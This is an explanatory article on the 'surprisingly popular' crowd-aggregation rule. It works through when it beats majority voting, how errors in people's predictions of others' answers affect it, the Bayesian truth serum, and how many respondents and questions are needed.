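Kong and colleagues dropped any answer that came from only one person or from no more than 3% of respondents. This prevents one person's odd answer from winning, but it also removes the right answer if too few people know it. When respondents were asked which river separates North Korea from China, the method found the right answer even though only three people gave it, against 74 for the most common answer. If only one person had given the right answer, it would have been discarded before the ranking began.

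When people write their own answers, someone has to decide which answers are the same. This is easy for "0.5" and "50%", but harder for explanations. When Kong and colleagues asked a class why bar chairs are high, they had to group the replies by hand. The most common reply was that the counter is high, while the reply the method ranked highest was that high chairs make eye contact easier with people who are standing.

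## How small can the correct minority be?

The correct minority has no fixed minimum size, because the limit depends on how people predict the group will vote, especially the people who are wrong. If they expect about 10% of the group to give the right answer, a correct minority needs slightly more than 10% of the vote to win. On the hardest questions in the original experiments, predictions were so inaccurate that the right answer would typically have needed about a third of the vote.

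### The threshold

Whether the surprisingly popular (SP) rule picks the right answer depends on three numbers:

- v, the share of respondents who vote for the right answer
- a, the average share that these correct voters predict for it
- b, the average share that the wrong voters predict for it

The predicted share is the average over both camps, va + (1 − v)b. SP picks the right answer when

v > va + (1 − v)b,

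which rearranges to

v > b ÷ (1 − a + b).

Rutchick and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east of Los Angeles. Most people say yes, but Reno is about 86 miles further west. Suppose 30% of people know this and predict that 15% will answer correctly, while the other 70% predict 10%. The average predicted share for the right answer is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. SP picks the right answer because its actual share, 30%, is higher than predicted.

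The threshold in this example is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 10.5%. If only 5% of people knew the answer and the predictions stayed the same, the predicted share would be about 10.3%, so SP would pick the wrong answer.

When the correct minority is small, the wrong voters make most of the predictions, so b matters more than a:

| Wrong voters predict (b) | Threshold if correct voters predict 15% | Threshold if correct voters predict 50% |
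|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 26.1% | 37.5% |

Lee and colleagues give a real example that resembles the Reno one. When people were asked whether Seattle is the capital of Washington, 68% said yes, but the group expected 89% to say so. The correct answer, no, got 32% of the vote against a predicted 11%. With similar predictions, it could probably have won with little more than a tenth of the vote.

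### Why ideal respondents never reach the limit

*Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models* describes SP as provably finding the truth in a large enough group even when experts are a minority. The proof sets no lower limit on the size of that minority, because ideal respondents predict less support for an answer when it is obscure.

Suppose an answer has a prior probability of one quarter, and 3% of people would choose it if it were right and 0.5% if it were wrong. If it is right, the 3% who choose it are 2/3 sure of it and predict that 2.2% of people will agree, while everyone else predicts 1.1%. The threshold is therefore also about 1.1%, well below the actual 3%. If both vote shares were a tenth as large, at 0.3% and 0.05%, the threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

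Real people would have to be very accurate to achieve this. If 3% know the answer and expect 3% to agree with them, the others must predict less than 3% on average. If those who know expect 35% to agree, the others must predict less than 2%. A few careless predictions can prevent this. If one in twenty of the others writes 50%, that adds 2.5 percentage points to their average prediction, b.

The method of Chen and colleagues, which uses probabilities instead of votes, also leaves little room for error. They prove that it still works when individuals badly misjudge one another, as long as the misjudgment is not too large across the whole group. But if only 3% of people have evidence that depends on the truth, the group's average probability can differ by at most three percentage points between the two possible worlds, and a shared error of a few points could hide that difference.

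### What real predictions imply

Grüning and Krueger (2022), in *Vox Peritorum*, reanalysed the three original data sets with confidence ratings: the MIT laboratory's state capitals, the trivia questions and the skin lesions. They grouped the answers by whether each was correct and whether most people had given it. The table shows how large a minority would have to be for SP to choose its answer, calculated from their averages.

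| Actual size of the minority | Was it right? | Minority's prediction for its own answer | Majority's prediction for that answer | Share needed under SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 11% | yes | 35% | 33% | 34% |
| Under 11% | no | 58% | 28% | 40% |
| 39% to 49% | yes | 51% | 41% | 46% |
| 39% to 49% | no | 56% | 50% | 53% |

On the hardest questions (first row), the right answer got about 9% of the vote but would have needed 34%. From the close questions to the hardest ones, the right answer's actual share fell from about 45% to 9%, but the share predicted by those who voted wrong fell only from 41% to 33%. Ideal respondents would have predicted less than 9% on the hardest questions.

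The first row contains only 14 correct answers, so the 35% is uncertain. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the threshold would still be 28% if the correct voters had predicted 15%. A bigger limitation is that the averages combine very different questions. On the Seattle and Philadelphia questions, people expected far fewer correct answers than on the typical question in this table, so a minority of about a third could win.

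High predictions also protect against false reversals. The small wrong minorities in the second row would have needed 40% of the vote, so SP would rarely have chosen their answers. On the close questions, a right minority needed about 46% and a wrong one about 53%. That seven-point gap helps SP distinguish right minorities from wrong ones, but it is small compared with the errors in people's predictions.

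### How often is a small minority right?

Most very small minorities are wrong, at least on factual questions. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the size of the majority with its accuracy in nine data sets. In trivia and cancer diagnosis, near-unanimous majorities were almost always right.

They also fitted a curve to each data set. The table uses the average parameters of three of these curves to estimate how often a minority of a given size is right. The trivia set had 144 questions. In the cancer set, 40 dermatologists judged 108 skin lesions, and in the football set, 45 fans predicted 226 National Football League games.

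| Size of the minority | Right on trivia | Right on cancer diagnosis | Right on football |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 7% | 2% | 24% |
| 20% | 22% | 9% | 29% |
| 30% | 39% | 19% | 36% |

The 5% figure for trivia is an extrapolation. Most of those questions had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single vote was more than 5% of the total. The football figures are higher because upsets happen, and the few fans who predicted them didn't necessarily know anything special.

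For a set of trivia questions, Lee and Lee estimate that a majority needs about 65% of the vote to have an even chance of being right, so a larger minority, such as 40%, is more likely to be right than the majority. They suggest that some of the questions were misleading and led most people to the same false belief.

The simulations by Prelec and colleagues show a similar pattern even with ideal respondents. A 90% majority was right about 90% of the time, but a 55% majority was little better than chance. In their model, a 90% majority can be wrong only if its answer would have received more than 90% of the vote in the world where it was true. This seldom happened because the simulations drew the vote shares at random.

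When so few small minorities are right, false reversals can outnumber correct ones even if SP rarely overturns a correct majority. Suppose 5% of people disagree with the rest on each of 100 trivia questions, and the minority is right on two. If SP corrected both errors but also overturned one in twenty of the 98 correct majorities, it would make two correct reversals and about five false ones.

### Panels in which nobody knows

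A small group may include no one who knows the answer. If 5% of a population are experts on a question, a random panel of 20 has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including no experts, a 38% chance of including exactly one, and a 26% chance of including two or more.

If experts predict that 15% of people will share their answer and everyone else predicts 3%, SP picks the right answer when more than 3.4% of the group votes for it. If 5% of the population are experts and nobody else votes for the right answer by luck, SP would always be right in a very large group. In a randomly drawn panel of 20, one expert is enough, but SP would still fail in the 36% of panels that have none. If the others predict 10%, as in the Reno example, SP needs three experts, and only about 8% of panels would have that many.

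To have a 95% chance of including at least one expert, a random panel needs 59 members if 5% of the population are experts, 99 if 3% are and 299 if 1% are. The panel could be smaller if its members were chosen for their knowledge of the subject, but someone would have to be able to identify those people in advance.

SP's result does not show when a group has no experts. If all 20 people vote for the wrong answer and predict that 97% will agree, that answer is three percentage points more popular than predicted, so SP picks it, just as it would pick a right answer with unanimous support.

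A larger group doesn't help if the whole population lacks the knowledge. This may have happened in the experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which 199 participants recruited at the National University of Singapore judged the prices of digital collectibles. Their method put none of the four most expensive items in the top price range and put three of them in the lowest. A majority vote based on the participants' average beliefs put all four in the lowest range.

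### Wrong minorities that look like experts

A wrong minority can also win if it is slightly larger than people expect. Suppose a group has to say whether people have landed on the Moon. In this invented example, 5% say no and predict that 10% will agree with them. The other 95% say yes and predict that 3% will say no. The predicted share for "no" is

0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 3% = 3.35%.

The actual share of deniers is 5%, but the majority predicted 3%, so SP concludes that nobody has landed on the Moon. If the majority had predicted 5%, SP would have given the right answer. SP made a similar error when it awarded a football game to the Cleveland Browns.

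If those 5% were experts on some obscure fact, they could give the same predictions, and SP should choose their answer. The rule can't distinguish the two cases because the votes and predictions are identical. A threshold low enough for a 5% minority of experts to win therefore also lets a 5% minority of cranks win.

Prelec admitted to Scientific American that minorities can be "wildly off-bat". He argued that the method works in the many situations where knowledge forms a hierarchy, so that experts know both the answer and what non-experts will think. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, for example, can easily see why others would say Philadelphia. But someone who believes a conspiracy theory may also think she knows something others don't, and may correctly expect most people to disagree.

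Grüning and Krueger suggest looking for people who are highly confident but expect relatively few others to agree. In their reanalysis, correct minorities were slightly more confident than wrong ones (71% against 68%) and expected slightly less agreement (52% against 55%). These differences are too small to identify experts reliably on a single question. The description would also fit people who confidently hold a false belief that they know is unpopular, such as that the Moon landings were faked.

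### When can predictions identify the experts?

Another rule picks the answer whose voters better predicted the group's average probability. This rule did well in the reanalysis of the Melbourne data. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy* that it finds the right answer in large groups if people who answer correctly also tend to be better at predicting others' responses.

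The same idea, applied to vote shares instead of probabilities, gives the right answer in both examples above. On Reno, the correct voters underestimate their own share by 15 points and the wrong voters underestimate that share by 20, so the correct voters win. On the Moon landings, the deniers are off by five points and everyone else by two, so the deniers lose.

But a group of real experts who made up 5% and predicted 10% would lose too. If the others predicted 3%, the experts would have to predict between 3% and 7% to win. So under this version, very rare experts can win only if they know almost exactly how rare they are.

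Zhang and colleagues' condition is close to assuming that the rule works, since the rule selects the camp with the better predictions. The condition is still useful because researchers can test it on questions with known answers, and it held for nearly all the Melbourne capitals. But nobody can check it on a new question without knowing the answer.

*Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) studies what predictions can guarantee in a simpler setting, where two experts each recommend one of two actions and predict the other's recommendation. The person combining their advice doesn't know how the experts' evidence is related. The paper measures a method by its regret, which is how much worse it can do than someone who knows that relationship.

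The predictions do not improve the guarantee if the evidence is unrestricted. They help if the two experts' evidence is independent given the truth. The best deterministic rule that uses predictions then has a maximum regret of 1/3, whereas no deterministic rule without them can guarantee less than 1/2. If the rule may randomize, this advantage disappears unless the experts receive the same kind of evidence and that evidence meets a further condition.

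## What happens when people misjudge what others will answer?

Mistaken predictions change the answer that the surprisingly popular (SP) rule picks only if they move the average prediction from one side of the actual vote share to the other. People who predict a 50:50 split because they have no idea usually make SP more likely to pick the majority answer, while people who overestimate the support for their own answer can make it less likely to. The most harmful mistake is to write down one's own belief instead of predicting what others will say.

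### How accurate are the predictions?

People predict one another only moderately well. In the first football study, predicted and actual agreement had a correlation of about 0.3, and the coding error that Lee and colleagues later corrected did not affect this result. If the figure describes individual predictions and people's errors are independent, averaging 18 predictions would raise the correlation to about 0.8. But people share many of their errors, and averaging doesn't remove those. SP would make mistakes even with a perfect correlation if the group always guessed 20 points too high.

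In the original trivia study, the average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of the questions, but individual predictions were more spread out. The table gives Prelec and colleagues' figures for how many individual predictions fell in that range and how closely people's predictions followed their own beliefs about the answer.

| Data set | Predictions between 40% and 60% | Correlation with the person's own belief |
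|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 36% | 0.64 (MIT laboratory only) |
| Trivia | 56% | 0.48 |
| Skin lesions | 30% | 0.87 |
| Art, laypeople | 29% | no confidence ratings |
| Art, professionals | 19% | no confidence ratings |

The dermatologists used an 11-point scale, so their 30% counts the three middle points.

A prediction near 50% is accurate when the vote is close. But the share of right answers to the trivia questions in the pilot surveys ranged from about 10% to 90%, so many of these predictions must have been far off. Grüning and Krueger's results for the hardest questions support the same conclusion.

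### Answering 50:50

Prelec and colleagues expected that people who found it too difficult to predict others' answers would answer 50:50 or guess at random. They claimed that this would move the surprisingly popular rule closer to the majority without compromising "its correct directional influence".

On the Reno question, where 30% of people give the right answer and the average prediction for it is 11.5%, SP corrects the majority easily. Now suppose that half the people in each camp answer 50% instead. The predicted share becomes

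0.5 × 11.5% + 0.5 × 50% = 30.75%.

That is just above the actual 30%, so SP picks the wrong answer instead of correctly overturning the majority. It would have picked the right answer if fewer than 48% of respondents had answered 50:50.

The claim about direction is right in this case. Let v be an answer's actual share, p the average prediction of those who make a real attempt, and h the fraction of people who answer 50:50. The gap between the actual and predicted shares is then

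(1 − h)(v − p) + h(v − ½).

SP would normally use the first bracketed difference, v − p, and a majority vote uses v − ½. The 50:50 answers therefore turn SP into a compromise between the two methods. They can change SP's verdict only when the two methods disagree, and then only to the majority's answer.

Predictions of a 50:50 split can stop the surprisingly popular (SP) rule from overturning the majority, whether the majority is right or wrong. In the Moon landing example, 5% of people deny the landings and the average predicted share of deniers is 3.35%, so SP sides with the deniers. If just 4% of respondents predicted a 50:50 split, the average would rise above 5% and SP would give the right answer. But if the 5% minority were experts who were right, the same predictions would make SP reject their answer.

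The formula assumes that people who predict a 50:50 split would otherwise have predicted the same average as everyone else. If most of them voted the same way, their predictions can make SP reject the majority answer. Suppose 60% of a group correctly say yes and predict a 70% yes vote, while the other 40% say no and predict a 40% yes vote. The average prediction is 58%, so SP correctly picks yes. If all the no voters predict 50% instead, the average rises to 62% and SP wrongly picks no. This could easily happen, because people who get a question wrong are often guessing.

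Random guesses also add noise. If people choose any number from 0% to 100% with equal probability, their guesses average 50% over many people, but a small group's average can be noticeably higher or lower. In a panel of 20 where ten people guess at random and the other ten have the same average prediction as before, the predicted share would have a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points. On the Reno question, the correct reversal would still occur by chance about 43% of the time. In the 60% example with the original predictions, ten random guesses would produce a false reversal about 9% of the time, whereas ten answers of exactly 50% would produce none.

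### Assuming that others agree

Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, illustrates the false consensus effect with a survey in which 42% of people had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of others had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%. Both groups were far off, but in opposite directions, so the average guess was about 46%, only four points too high.

This cancelling helps SP. Suppose each person starts from the same estimate of the vote and mixes it with their own answer, treating themselves as a sample of one. Someone who gives their own answer a weight w predicts

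w × (100% if they chose the answer, 0% if they didn't) + (1 − w) × the shared estimate.

Suppose each voter's prediction gives weight w to their own answer and 1 − w to an estimate that everyone shares. The group's average prediction is then w times the actual share plus (1 − w) times the shared estimate. This multiplies the gap between the actual and predicted shares by 1 − w. As long as w is below 1, the gap keeps its sign and SP picks the same answer. If 30% of people are right, the shared estimate is 10% and w is one half, the right voters predict 55% and the wrong voters 5%. The average is 20%, so the gap falls from 20 points to 10, and other errors can more easily reverse it. If w is 1, everyone expects complete agreement with their own answer, so the gap is zero and SP ends in a tie.

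People may instead all add the same number of points to their own side. The larger camp has more influence on the average, so the predicted share of the majority's answer rises. That makes it easier for any minority answer to win, whether right or wrong. On the Reno question, a five-point shift lowers the predicted share of the right answer from 11.5% to 9.5%. In the 60% example, a 15-point shift makes the yes voters predict 85% and the no voters 25%. The average rises to 61%, above the actual 60%, so SP overturns the correct majority.

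The effect of a misjudgment also depends on who makes it. On the Reno question, SP would still be right if the correct voters predicted that as many as 76% of people would give their answer. A smaller error by the wrong voters would make SP fail, because it picks their answer once they predict more than about 36% for the right one.

Using the median prediction instead of the mean could limit the damage from careless answers, but with real respondents the median may just be the prediction of the larger camp. In the original 60% example the median is 70%, so using it would cause a false reversal that the mean avoids. The median would work as well as the mean if respondents were ideal, because each of them would underestimate the share of people giving the right answer unless certain of it.

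### Confusing one's own belief with the vote

Some people may answer "What percentage will say true?" with the probability that the statement is true. If everyone did this on the Philadelphia question, the average "prediction" in the idealised model would be 50%, below the actual yes vote of 67%, so SP would wrongly pick yes. No adjustment to the rule could fix this in general, because the organiser would have only votes and confidences, which Prelec and colleagues proved are not enough to identify the correct answer.

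The high correlations in the table above, particularly the dermatologists' 0.87, are a reason to suspect this mistake, but they don't prove it. Even in the ideal model, people who are surer of an answer should also expect more votes for it, so predictions and beliefs would be perfectly correlated on any one question.

Prelec and colleagues suggest that asking for predictions before confidence, or not asking for confidence at all, might help people avoid confusing the two. They also suggest explicitly telling respondents to consider whether they are in the minority and what people with a different view might think. They present these as ideas for future tests.

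### The wording of the question

Prelec and colleagues asked respondents what percentage of people would say "true", whereas the football study asked them what percentage would pick the same team as they did. The second wording draws attention to the respondent's own choice, so it could plausibly encourage false consensus. Nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

On a close question, shifting predictions by a few percentage points through wording can change the answer SP picks. Suppose 55% of a group say that a statement is true. If asked how many will say "true", they predict 57%, so SP picks "false". If asked how many will say "false", they predict 48%, which implies 52% for "true", so SP picks "true". An organiser could ask half the group each version and average the predictions for "true", which would give 54.5% here, so SP would pick "true" by half a percentage point.

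McCoy and Prelec took half the questions in each set of the original data and swapped "true" and "false" in the votes, predictions and right answers. This doesn't affect SP, because the actual and predicted shares swap together. But relabelling answers that people have already given can't show how they would respond to a different question. McCoy and Prelec say it is still unknown whether doctors would answer "True or false, is this lesion malignant?" the same way as "Is this lesion benign or malignant?"

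### Dishonest predictions

A dishonest respondent can help an answer win by underpredicting its support. In a panel of 20, someone who expects 60% support for that answer but writes 0% lowers the average prediction by three percentage points. Three people doing this would lower it by nine.

Prelec and colleagues propose discouraging this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that Prelec introduced in 2004. It uses the same answers and predictions as SP and gives each person a score with two parts:

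score = ln(x ÷ ȳ) + α × Σₖ xₖ ln(yₖ ÷ xₖ)

In the first part, x is the actual share of people who chose the same answer as this person, and ȳ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer (the nth root of the product of n predictions). This part is positive if the answer is more popular than predicted. In the second part, xₖ is the actual share who chose answer k, and yₖ is the person's own prediction of that share. This part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count.

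Paying people just for agreeing with others would not work as well. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photograph she is labelling. If she is paid for matching other people's labels, she should write "lynx", because few of them will know the exact species. The truth serum removes the advantage of the obvious answer by dividing its popularity by its predicted popularity.

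The Philadelphia model shows why honesty pays. These are the scores that each kind of voter expects from the first part of the formula, given what they believe:

| | If they answer "yes" | If they answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who believes "yes" | +0.01 | −0.55 |
| Someone who believes "no" | −0.14 | +0.32 |

Both do better by telling the truth. The second part penalises dishonest predictions. If α is 1, a no voter who honestly predicts 29% for "no" loses about 0.005 points when the actual share is 33%. If she writes 1% to help "no" win, she loses about 0.9, which is more than the 0.62 she earns for her answer. If she wrote 0%, her loss would formally be infinite.

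The truth serum works only if respondents share a model of how answers and evidence are related, although the organiser doesn't need to know the model. Respondents must also apply Bayes' rule to their own opinions, expect others to be honest, and belong to a group large enough that their own vote hardly affects the shares. The first two requirements are much the same as SP's, so the truth serum can motivate people to report their predictions honestly but can't give them the shared knowledge that would make those predictions accurate.

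Respondents must also care only about their score. Lehmann assumes this for all such payment schemes and notes that people who care about the final decision behave differently. Those people are also the most likely to manipulate SP, and a bonus will stop them only if they value it more than getting their way. Lehmann also warns that respondents can collude to raise their rewards.

He reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and concludes that the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He advises against using them in science, policy or business for now, mainly because most are too complicated for respondents to understand. Few people could work out from the formula above that honesty is their best strategy, so an organiser would probably have to ask them to take it on trust.

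### A statistical model of the errors

SP treats every prediction as exact. McCoy and Prelec instead assume that people calculate roughly as the ideal respondents do but make errors, and they estimate the size of those errors. For a question with two answers, their model needs only the votes and predictions that SP uses.

1. List the unknowns: which answer is true, its prior probability, how common each kind of evidence would be if each answer were true, and how noisy the votes and predictions are.
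2. Assume only, as the theory behind SP does, that evidence for an answer is more common when that answer is true.
3. For any set of values, calculate what ideal respondents would vote and predict.
4. Allow real votes and predictions to differ from these. People usually vote for the answer they consider more likely, but not always, and their predictions scatter around the ideal value in a bell curve cut off at 0% and 100%.
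5. Have a computer try 50,000 sets of values, favouring those that fit the actual votes and predictions, and discard the first 5,000.
6. Count how often each answer is the true one in the remaining sets. This gives its probability.

When the same people answer several questions, the model can also estimate each person's expertise, a number I between 0 and 1. If an ordinary respondent has a probability p of getting evidence for the right answer, a person with expertise I has a probability of p + I(1 − p). For example, an expertise of 0.5 would raise a 40% chance to 70%.

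On the original 490 items, the model made 27% fewer errors than the majority when it treated each question separately. SP made 21.3% fewer, so the model made about 7% fewer errors than SP. That difference was not statistically significant (P > .2), and the two methods usually chose the same answer. The model's probabilities also had a smaller average squared error than SP's verdicts. This advantage is less impressive than it sounds, because SP gives only a yes or no and so gets the maximum squared error whenever it is wrong.

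Using all the questions in a set together significantly reduced errors further (P < .01), but the improvement was small except in two of the capitals studies. The expertise estimates were more successful and correlated at 0.79 with the 220 respondents' accuracy, although the model had no access to the right answers. Adding people's confidence to the model made little difference.

The model needed people's predictions of how others would answer. When McCoy and Prelec removed these predictions, the model's probabilities followed the vote shares almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.995. There is also some evidence that the predictions reflect real common knowledge. The model estimated how likely each city had seemed to be the capital before anyone used private knowledge. These estimates correlated at about 0.5 with the number of search results that mentioned the city and state together.

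The model is best suited to random errors, because it assumes that predictions scatter evenly around the ideal value, apart from the cut-offs. It has no separate term for the bias of a group that predicts too close to 50:50 or overestimates the vote for a famous city by 20 points, so such a bias could be misread as a different prior. McCoy and Prelec acknowledge that if everyone predicts 50% on every question, the predictions are useless to the model too.

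All these figures come from the 2017 preprint. In the published version, *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model of Crowd Wisdom* (2024), McCoy and Prelec say that the model overcomes several of SP's limitations. The model produces probabilities and learns from several questions, but the preprint's results don't show that it picks the right answer to a single question more often than SP does.

### Can people learn to predict better?

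As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly assigned people to training, payment or different wording and measured whether SP became more accurate. The original capitals studies can't settle the question, because the groups with and without a bonus for good predictions also differed in other ways.

The closest experiment with people, which Lehmann describes, is by Karger and colleagues (2021). They randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three groups, each of which worked on ten forecasting tasks. One group received no reward for accuracy, one earned more for forecasts close to the truth, and one earned more for predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. Paying people to predict the superforecasters' answers made their forecasts significantly more accurate than offering no reward.

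This suggests that people try harder when they are paid to predict others. But the participants may have assumed that the superforecasters were nearly always right, in which case the best strategy was to look for the truth. SP depends on a different skill, which is predicting the answers of an ordinary group, including its mistakes.

An experiment with language models found little benefit from incentives. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models forecast whether six other models would answer each of 100 questions correctly. Presenting the task as a bet with pretend money improved accuracy by only a couple of percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Each condition had 5,400 forecasts, but they came from nine runs over the same 600 question-model pairs, so they provide much less evidence than 5,400 independent forecasts would. The six models answered correctly 73%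 of the time, so a forecaster could have matched that accuracy by always predicting success.

Prelec and colleagues make two further suggestions that would be easy to test. An organiser could tell respondents who else is in the group, which would help a specialist judge how many others share her training. The organiser could also ask anyone who gives the same prediction for every question whether they mean it.

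An organiser may also be able to detect unreliable predictions afterwards. Kong and colleagues calculated how poorly each question's answers and predictions fitted their assumption that better-informed people can foresee the mistakes of others. The fit was better on the questions their method got right, so an organiser could treat a poor fit as a warning, even without knowing the right answer. SP has no equivalent check, because a single average prediction can't show whether the people who made the predictions understood one another.

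## How many respondents and how many questions does it need?

The surprisingly popular (SP) rule needs about 20 respondents to give a trustworthy verdict on a question when most people share a mistake that they expect nearly everyone to make, but it may need hundreds when the actual and predicted votes are close. A study needs well over 100 questions to have a good chance of showing that SP is more accurate than a majority vote, even if its respondents are ideal.

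### One dissenter in a panel of five

Suppose that 90% of a population would answer an easy question correctly and 10% would get it wrong. Those who get it wrong predict that 30% of people will agree with them. Everyone else predicts that 10% will give the wrong answer. In a very large group, the wrong answer gets 10% of the vote, and its predicted share is

0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%.

The wrong answer is less popular than predicted, so SP agrees with the majority and is right.

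If one person in a random panel of five from the same population is wrong, the wrong answer gets 20% of the vote. Its predicted share is (30% + 4 × 10%) ÷ 5 = 14%, so SP picks the wrong answer even though four of the five people are right. At least one person is wrong in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of panels. A majority vote fails only if three or more members are wrong, which happens in 0.9% of panels.

Most of the predictions in this example are exactly right for the population, but no answer can get 10% of the vote in a panel of five, so the wrong answer gets either nothing or at least 20%. Adding two members makes SP worse, because one vote in seven (14%) is still above the wrong answer's 12.5% threshold under the formula, and 52% of seven-member panels include somebody who is wrong.

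The same sensitivity helps SP when the dissenter is right. On the Reno question, 30% of people know the answer and predict that 15% will give it, while the others predict 10%. With one informed member in a panel of five, the right answer gets 20% of the vote against an average prediction of 11%, so SP picks it. At least one member is informed in 83% of panels, whereas a majority vote is right in 16%.

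The table shows how often each method is wrong in larger panels. A tied vote counts as half an error, and everyone who gives the same answer is assumed to make the same prediction.

| Panel size | Easy question: SP wrong | Easy question: majority wrong | Reno: SP wrong | Reno: majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% | 17% | 84% |
| 10 | 26% | 0.1% | 15% | 90% |
| 20 | 32% | under 0.1% | 4% | 97% |
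| 50 | 23% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

On the Reno question, SP quickly becomes reliable as respondents are added. On the easy question, it improves slowly and unevenly because the wrong answer needs a whole number of votes to be chosen: two out of ten (20%), three out of 20 (15%) or seven out of 50 (14%).

Which method is better overall depends on the mix of questions. If all the questions are of these two kinds, a panel of five makes fewer errors with SP only when more than 37% of them are like Reno. The break-even point is 26% for panels of 10 or 20 and 19% for panels of 50. For comparison, the majority was wrong on 23% of the Melbourne science statements.

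### How many respondents are enough?

The answer depends on the distance between the minority answer's share in the population and the share it needs to win. Call these v and t. For SP to reach the same verdict as it would in a very large group 95% of the time, the panel needs roughly

n = 2.7 × v(1 − v) ÷ (v − t)²

members. Halving the distance between v and t quadruples the number.

| Question | Minority answer's share (v) | Share it needs (t) | Respondents needed |
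|---|---|---|---|
| Reno | 30% | 10.5% | 15 |
| Philadelphia, ideal model | 33% | 17% | 22 |
| McCoy and Prelec's example with a five-point gap | 30% | 25% | about 230 |
| Easy question, 10% wrong | 10% | 12.5% | about 390 |

These figures are too low for real panels because people who agree on the answer still make different predictions. If individual predictions vary with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the number of respondents needed rises from 15 to 18 for the Reno question and from 390 to about 660 for the easy question.

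An organiser won't know v and t in advance, so they can't use the table to decide how many people to recruit for a new question. The table does show that a panel of 20 can recognise a widespread misconception but can't reliably settle a close comparison. Most questions in the original studies had between 20 and 51 respondents. The average predictions of the 20 art professionals imply that "expensive" typically needed five votes to win, so one person's vote could decide the verdict.

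For rankings, Hosseini and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite groups, but it requires far more responses than they collected. For true/false questions, nobody seems to have published an equally general result that allows for errors in people's predictions.

### Requiring a minimum gap

One way to reduce false reversals is to keep the majority's answer unless the other answer's share exceeds its predicted share by a minimum number of percentage points. Ordinary SP sets no minimum, and a very high one turns the rule back into a majority vote.

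The next table gives the error rates for the same two questions.

| Panel size | Easy question, no minimum | Reno, no minimum | Easy question, 5 points | Reno, 5 points | Easy question, 10 points | Reno, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 17% | 41% | 17% | 8% | 53% |
| 10 | 26% | 15% | 26% | 15% | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 32% | 4% | 13% | 11% | 4% | 24% |
| 50 | 23% | 0.1% | 2% | 1% | 0.1% | 8% |

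In a panel of 50, requiring a gap of at least five points prevents most false reversals and almost no correct ones. In a panel of five, this minimum changes nothing, because a single dissenter produces a gap of six points on the easy question and nine on Reno. A ten-point minimum rules out both of these reversals, so SP makes far fewer errors on the easy question but loses most of its correct reversals on Reno.

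Requiring a gap of at least seven or eight points would separate the two cases perfectly when there is one dissenter. But the gaps differ only because the mistaken dissenter predicts 30% agreement and the informed one predicts 15%. Real predictions vary far more than that, so the threshold would be unreliable in practice.

Lee and colleagues found that SP's football picks were generally more accurate when the gap was wider, which gives some support for requiring a minimum gap. But nobody seems to have chosen a minimum in advance and tested it on new questions. Choosing one after the right answers are known would make the rule look better than it is.

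### Simulations with ideal respondents

Prelec and colleagues tested small groups by simulation. They generated 1,000 data sets of 50 questions each, with up to 1,000 ideal respondents, and drew random groups of 6, 12, 33 and 1,000 respondents.

1. It randomly chose a prior for the two possible answers and how common each of two kinds of evidence would be if each answer were true.
2. It started again if both kinds of evidence would lead people to vote the same way.
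3. It chose the true answer at random, using the prior as its probability.
4. It gave each respondent a piece of evidence and calculated that person's vote, confidence and prediction by Bayes' rule.

Individuals were right 75% of the time and the majority 86%. Prelec and colleagues describe the surprisingly popular rule as almost infallible in large groups and good but imperfect in small ones.

In the Philadelphia model, if each respondent has a one in three chance of knowing that the statement is false, SP is wrong about a single question 22% of the time with six respondents, 12% with 12 and 2% with 33, again counting ties as half an error.

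In these simulations, SP makes mistakes only when chance produces an unrepresentative group. The simulated respondents never guess carelessly, answer 50:50 or hold false beliefs about what other people think. The good results for groups of six and 12 are therefore a best case, and a real panel of the same size should do worse.

Step 2 also favours SP when results are expressed as a gain per question, because it removes the questions on which everybody would vote the same way. On those questions, SP and majority voting would have given the same answer.

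### Samples from real crowds

A more realistic test would draw small panels from a large group of real respondents and measure how often SP is right at each panel size. Nobody seems to have published such a test for SP itself. It would be easy to do, since Martinie and colleagues released every participant's answers to the Melbourne science statements.

*Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* (Peker, 2022) does this for a related method that produces a probability. Respondents give their own estimate and predict the group's average estimate. The method calculates the share of respondents who predicted an average higher than the actual one. If 20% did, it selects the estimate at the 80th percentile, so that about 20% of the estimates lie above it.

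One of Peker's data sets came from an experiment with 48 biased coins. Everyone saw some of the same flips of each coin, and many also saw extra flips of their own. They estimated how many heads would come up in 100 new flips. Between 101 and 125 people judged each coin, and Peker drew 1,000 random samples of people at each size from 10 to 100.

On Peker's scale, which roughly corresponds to a percentage reduction in error, the method had no clear advantage over a simple average with 10 people (95% interval −28 to 19). The interval was 4 to 38 with 30 people and 22 to 44 with 100. On the Melbourne science statements, the method already gained 0.73 to 2.65 points on the 100-point accuracy scale with 10 people, and it gained 2.94 to 3.68 points with 80.

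These results suggest that information about other people's answers becomes more useful as a panel grows from 10 to 30 members, but they don't give a minimum size for SP. Peker's method depends on the whole spread of estimates, which a small sample represents poorly, whereas SP needs only two averages. The intervals also describe average performance over 48 coins or 500 statements, and the result for any single question would vary much more. For very small samples, Peker recommends simple methods or minimal pivoting, one of the methods compared on the Melbourne data.

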